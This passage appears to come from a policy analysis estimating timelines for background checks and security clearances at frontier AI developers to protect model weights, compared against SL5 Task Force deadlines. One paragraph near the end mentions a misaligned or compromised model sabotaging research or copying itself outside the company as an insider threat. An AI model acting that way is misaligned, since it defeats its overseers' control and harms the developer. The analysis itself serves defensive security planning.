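| **Total, in months** | **6 / 18** | **15 / 56** | **31 / 96** |

In the fast version of company checks, a screening firm searches everyone's records and the company interviews only the people who handle model weights. In the slow version, the company interviews all 5,300 employees and their references. At 15 hours a person, vetting 500 people a month would take 7,500 hours a month, or about 54 full-time investigators. The interviews would cost around $8 million in total at $100 an hour. Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, so it could easily afford them, but it might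 struggle to find 54 good investigators.

**Clearances for staff with access to weights.** The fast version assumes that the developer already has a facility clearance and a classified contract, and that its sponsor agrees to extend the contract to these employees. The slow version assumes that the company starts with no sponsor and spends a year and a half on the facility clearance and the questions about foreign ownership. In a group of 200, the last case to finish will almost certainly take longer than the eight-month average used here. Both versions also assume that these employees have a lawful need for classified information, which guarding commercial weights does not give them.

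Clearing every eligible employee would require a new law, because no existing power lets an agency clear a company's whole workforce to protect trade secrets. Congress would be quick to pass one in twelve months. Three years allows for one failed bill and another attempt.

A programme becomes useful before it finishes, because people receive their clearances along the way. In the slow version for weight staff, the first employees would have clearances after about 26 months if their cases took the average time, and roughly nine in ten of the staff would have them after 44 months. The company could give its most sensitive jobs to the people who cleared first.

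### What sets the pace

Vetting one developer would add little to DCSA's workload. Its investigators currently handle 389 highest-tier cases a day, so vetting 400 staff with access to model weights would add about one day's work. Vetting 4,240 employees would add about 3 percent to a year's volume.

DCSA would find it harder to absorb cases from several developers at once. Five companies of Anthropic's size could submit about 21,000 cases, slightly more than the whole rise in DCSA's inventory between March and June 2026. These would add to an inventory that, by the Performance Accountability Council's wider count, had already grown by more than half between January and the end of June. Many of the interviews would take place around San Francisco, where DCSA might run short of investigators even if it had enough nationally.

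If DCSA hired enough investigators to halve the 97-day average for a contractor's Top Secret investigation, the fast programme for weight staff would finish in about 13 months rather than 15. Halving the 126 days of adjudication instead would save slightly more, about two months.

The sponsor makes a much bigger difference in the slow version. If it accepted all 400 cases in the first month instead of 20 a month, the programme would take 37 months instead of 56. Halving the set-up time would save another nine months. For a single developer, the number of investigators therefore matters less than whether an agency will sponsor the cases, how many it will take at once and what legal basis it has for doing so.

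Money doesn't solve this, because a company can't buy a sponsor. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. A company with money can pay lawyers to answer the foreign-ownership questions quickly and help its staff fill in their forms correctly, which might save weeks.

### Employees whom no wait will clear

If between 50 and 80 percent of the staff are US citizens, 1,060 to 2,650 of the 5,300 employees are ineligible for a clearance and will still lack one when the programme ends. The 50 to 80 percent range is an assumption, because developers don't publish the figure.

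A company with more non-citizens would also finish sooner, because it would submit fewer cases. The fast version in the table takes 31 months partly because it leaves out half the workforce. Anyone who promises to clear a developer by a certain date should therefore state what share of the staff will hold a clearance by then.

In the table, citizens fill all the jobs with access to weights. If a developer has 400 such jobs and the people in them now have the same mix of citizenship as the assumed workforce, 80 to 200 of those people would have to move to other work. The company would then have to recruit replacements and put them through the same queue. It also could not turn away permanent residents without a legal requirement for citizenship. Some permanent residents will become citizens during a multi-year programme, but that depends on when they got their green cards, not on how fast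 DCSA works.

Staff abroad are a further, smaller group. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 employees in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Those who are not US citizens could at best go through British vetting, which requires a British sponsor.

### Why a growing company is never fully cleared

Hiring lengthens all these estimates. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Anthropic added a little over 200 people a month on average. Assuming it keeps adding people at that rate is probably optimistic, because the company has been growing exponentially.

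The slow programme of company checks would take about 30 months instead of 18, because the same investigators would also have to check the new hires. The fast programme for all eligible employees would take 47 months instead of 31. The slow programme for the same employees would never finish, because each month the sponsor would accept 100 cases while the company hired about 166 more eligible people, so the backlog would grow for as long as hiring continued.

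Even a sponsor that accepted every case immediately could not clear the whole staff of a growing company. Suppose the workforce grows at a steady rate *g*, and a clearance arrives *L* years after a person starts work. The only employees who have been there long enough to hold one are those the company already had *L* years ago. If it has *N* employees now, it had N × e^(−gL) then. Ignoring departures and refusals, this gives:

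**cleared share = e^(−gL)**

For a company that doubles every year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With a 243-day wait, *L* is about 0.67 years. The cleared share is then 63 percent, so about 37 percent of staff are always waiting. At Anthropic's recent growth rate, 48 percent would be waiting. A defence contractor growing by 20 percent a year would have only 11 percent waiting, which helps explain why an eight-month queue is more tolerable in that industry.

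Departures slightly raise the share of staff waiting for clearance, because replacements need vetting too. If employees leave at a rate *d*, the exponent becomes −(g + d)L. If staff doubled every year and a tenth left each year, about 41 percent would be waiting.

Non-citizens reduce the cleared share further. If 30 percent of the staff could never qualify, the company that doubles in size every year would have clearances for about 44 percent of its people, however long the programme ran.

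A developer can avoid most of this problem by keeping the number of jobs with access to weights constant. If that number stays at 400 while the company grows from 5,300 people to 10,000, the sponsor only has to clear replacements. If a tenth of the people in those jobs leave each year, that means 40 cases a year.

### Shortening the wait after a person starts

The formula counts only the time between an employee's first day and their clearance, so a company can improve the result even if DCSA gets no faster, for example by submitting cases earlier. Federal rules let a contractor submit a case once a candidate has accepted a written offer, so some of the wait can pass while the candidate works out their notice elsewhere. Few researchers would delay a new job for eight months, but three months might be realistic for someone finishing a doctorate.

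Interim decisions could help much more. The Performance Accountability Council wants agencies, by the end of fiscal year 2028, to make most preliminary decisions in the highest tier within 45 days. The table applies that target to a developer, but contractors' interim clearances go through a separate process and may take longer.

| Arrangement | Share waiting if staff double every year | Share waiting at Anthropic's recent pace |
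|---|---|---|
| Application on the first day, 243-day wait | 37% | 48% |
| Application three months before the first day | 25% | 34% |
| Interim clearance after 45 days for everyone | 8% | 11% |
| Interim clearance after 45 days for 70% of staff, full wait for the rest | 17% | 23% |

The last row is the most plausible for an AI company, since many researchers are unlikely to get interim clearances. If the company gave researchers with interim clearances the same access as fully cleared staff, it would also be relying on much less evidence about them.

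Escorts let people work before their clearance is decided, but they take up cleared employees' time. In a company of 1,000 eligible employees that doubles every year, 370 might be waiting and 630 cleared. If everyone waiting needed their own escort inside the secure area, 59 percent of the cleared employees would spend their day watching a colleague. If each escort could watch four people, that would fall to 15 percent. Escorts would be more practical for people who visit occasionally, such as a researcher who needs the protected network one afternoon a week.

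A developer can also hire people who already hold a clearance. DCSA takes about two days to approve the transfer of a worker the government has already vetted within the Department of War, according to the Performance Accountability Council's figures. About 984,000 contractor employees were enrolled in DCSA's continuous vetting in September 2026, according to ClearanceJobs. A developer needs a few hundred at most. Few of these employees can design a frontier model, but protecting the weights also takes system administrators, network engineers and security staff, and defence contractors employ many of them.

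Despite the two-day figure, an engineer's move to a new contract or programme can stall over an unresolved alert from continuous vetting. Contractors complained at the September meeting that they have no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts. The new job must also involve classified work, or the engineer's access will lapse.

### Comparing the estimates with the deadlines

To meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029, a programme would have to start no later than the month given, even if the staff grew no further. The month for the fast version is again before the slash.

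| Programme | Latest start to finish by the end of 2028 | Latest start to finish by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Company checks on everyone | July 2028 / July 2027 | July 2029 / July 2028 |
| Clearances for staff with access to weights | October 2027 / May 2024 | October 2028 / May 2025 |
| Clearances for every eligible employee | June 2026 / January 2021 | June 2027 / January 2022 |

A developer can finish company checks by both the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. It can also get clearances for staff with access to model weights by either date, but only if it already has a sponsor and a facility clearance, or can get them quickly. It can no longer clear every eligible employee by the end of 2028, and doing so by the end of 2029 would require Congress to pass a law within about a year of the programme's start.

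The Task Force's six-month limit for activating the highest level is harder to meet. The average Top Secret clearance takes eight months, so a company that submits its first cases on the day of the decision will miss the limit even if it needs no set-up time and its sponsor accepts everyone at once. People with simple histories could get interim clearances in time.

If the set-up were complete, the fast version of company checks would take less than four months and the slow version would take twelve. Fitting the slow version into six months would mean increasing the number of investigators from 54 to about 126. It would be easier to do the interviews before the decision than to add that many investigators.

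Developers' plans for automating AI research leave less time for vetting than the Task Force's target does. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A developer with a sponsor that began the fast programme for staff with access to model weights in December 2026 would also finish in March 2028.

Thiergart and colleagues quote an even shorter forecast from Anthropic's chief executive, that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its successor autonomously. They published the quotation in March 2026, which would mean roughly early 2027 to early 2028. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing, the company makes building such AI the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

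These dates are targets and forecasts, and companies often miss their own targets. But a developer whose business depends on automating research by 2028 cannot reasonably assume, when planning its security, that it will miss that date.

If AI agents ran most of the experiments that now require researchers to work with model weights, a company might need to clear only a few dozen people. But vetting staff would not protect against the agents themselves. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company as a distinct kind of insider threat.

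### Testing published timetables

Published timetables for securing a developer mostly cover security as a whole and don't give a separate time for vetting. The Task Force's timetable is the most specific. When the Task Force started work in March 2025, it had about 46 months until the end of 2028 and 58 until the end of 2029. The slow programme for weight staff takes 56 months, so a developer that began at once could have met the later date even if nearly everything went slowly. Twenty-one months have now passed, leaving about 37 until the later date. Vetting can still meet the Task Force's timetable only if a company avoids most of the delays in the slow programme or settles for company checks.

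Security chiefs at the developers have known about this timetable for a while. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO for their contributions, though they note that being thanked doesn't imply endorsement. Their draft focuses on steps with long lead times, which they say "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

Jeff Spinnanger's rough estimate of 48 months to begin compartmented intelligence work is near the slow end of the 15 to 56 months estimated for staff with access to model weights. This is roughly as expected, because his estimate covers more steps than the clearances alone. The slow progress that RAND's researchers and Nevo expected fits both clearance programmes better than it fits company checks, which a determined developer could finish in well under a year.

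### What has to start before a decision

The Energy Department's rules forbid clearing employees to create a reserve pool. A developer therefore cannot clear its key employees early, which would be the obvious way to keep the option of moving to the highest security level within six months.

The company can get around this only with real classified work that the same employees need to do now, or with a new law. For example, a modest contract to test models against classified cyberattack data could justify clearances for engineers who look after the weights, but only for those who also work on the tests.

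A new law would take the longest, and its timing is the hardest to predict, so developers that want one should already be asking Congress for it. They also have to start looking for a sponsor, preparing the paperwork for a facility clearance and seeking approval for secure rooms well before any decision, since each can take more than a year. These steps can overlap. A company can start collecting details of its foreign investors and loans while still negotiating a contract, and design the rooms before its executives have their clearances.

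The company should also reduce the number of people with access to weights early, even though this needs no outside permission. Under the slow assumptions, every 20 people removed from the list shorten the programme by a month. The company can then run its own checks on the remaining people, which protects the weights in the meantime and may reveal problems that would delay a clearance. At the same stage, it can ask those who will work on a classified contract about their citizenship, and begin recruiting cleared engineers for the jobs that others can't fill.

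Other measures can wait until the decision is made. A company can revoke most employees' access in a day. Within weeks, it can also assign escorts or require a second person to approve each operation, provided it has already cleared enough people to do that work.
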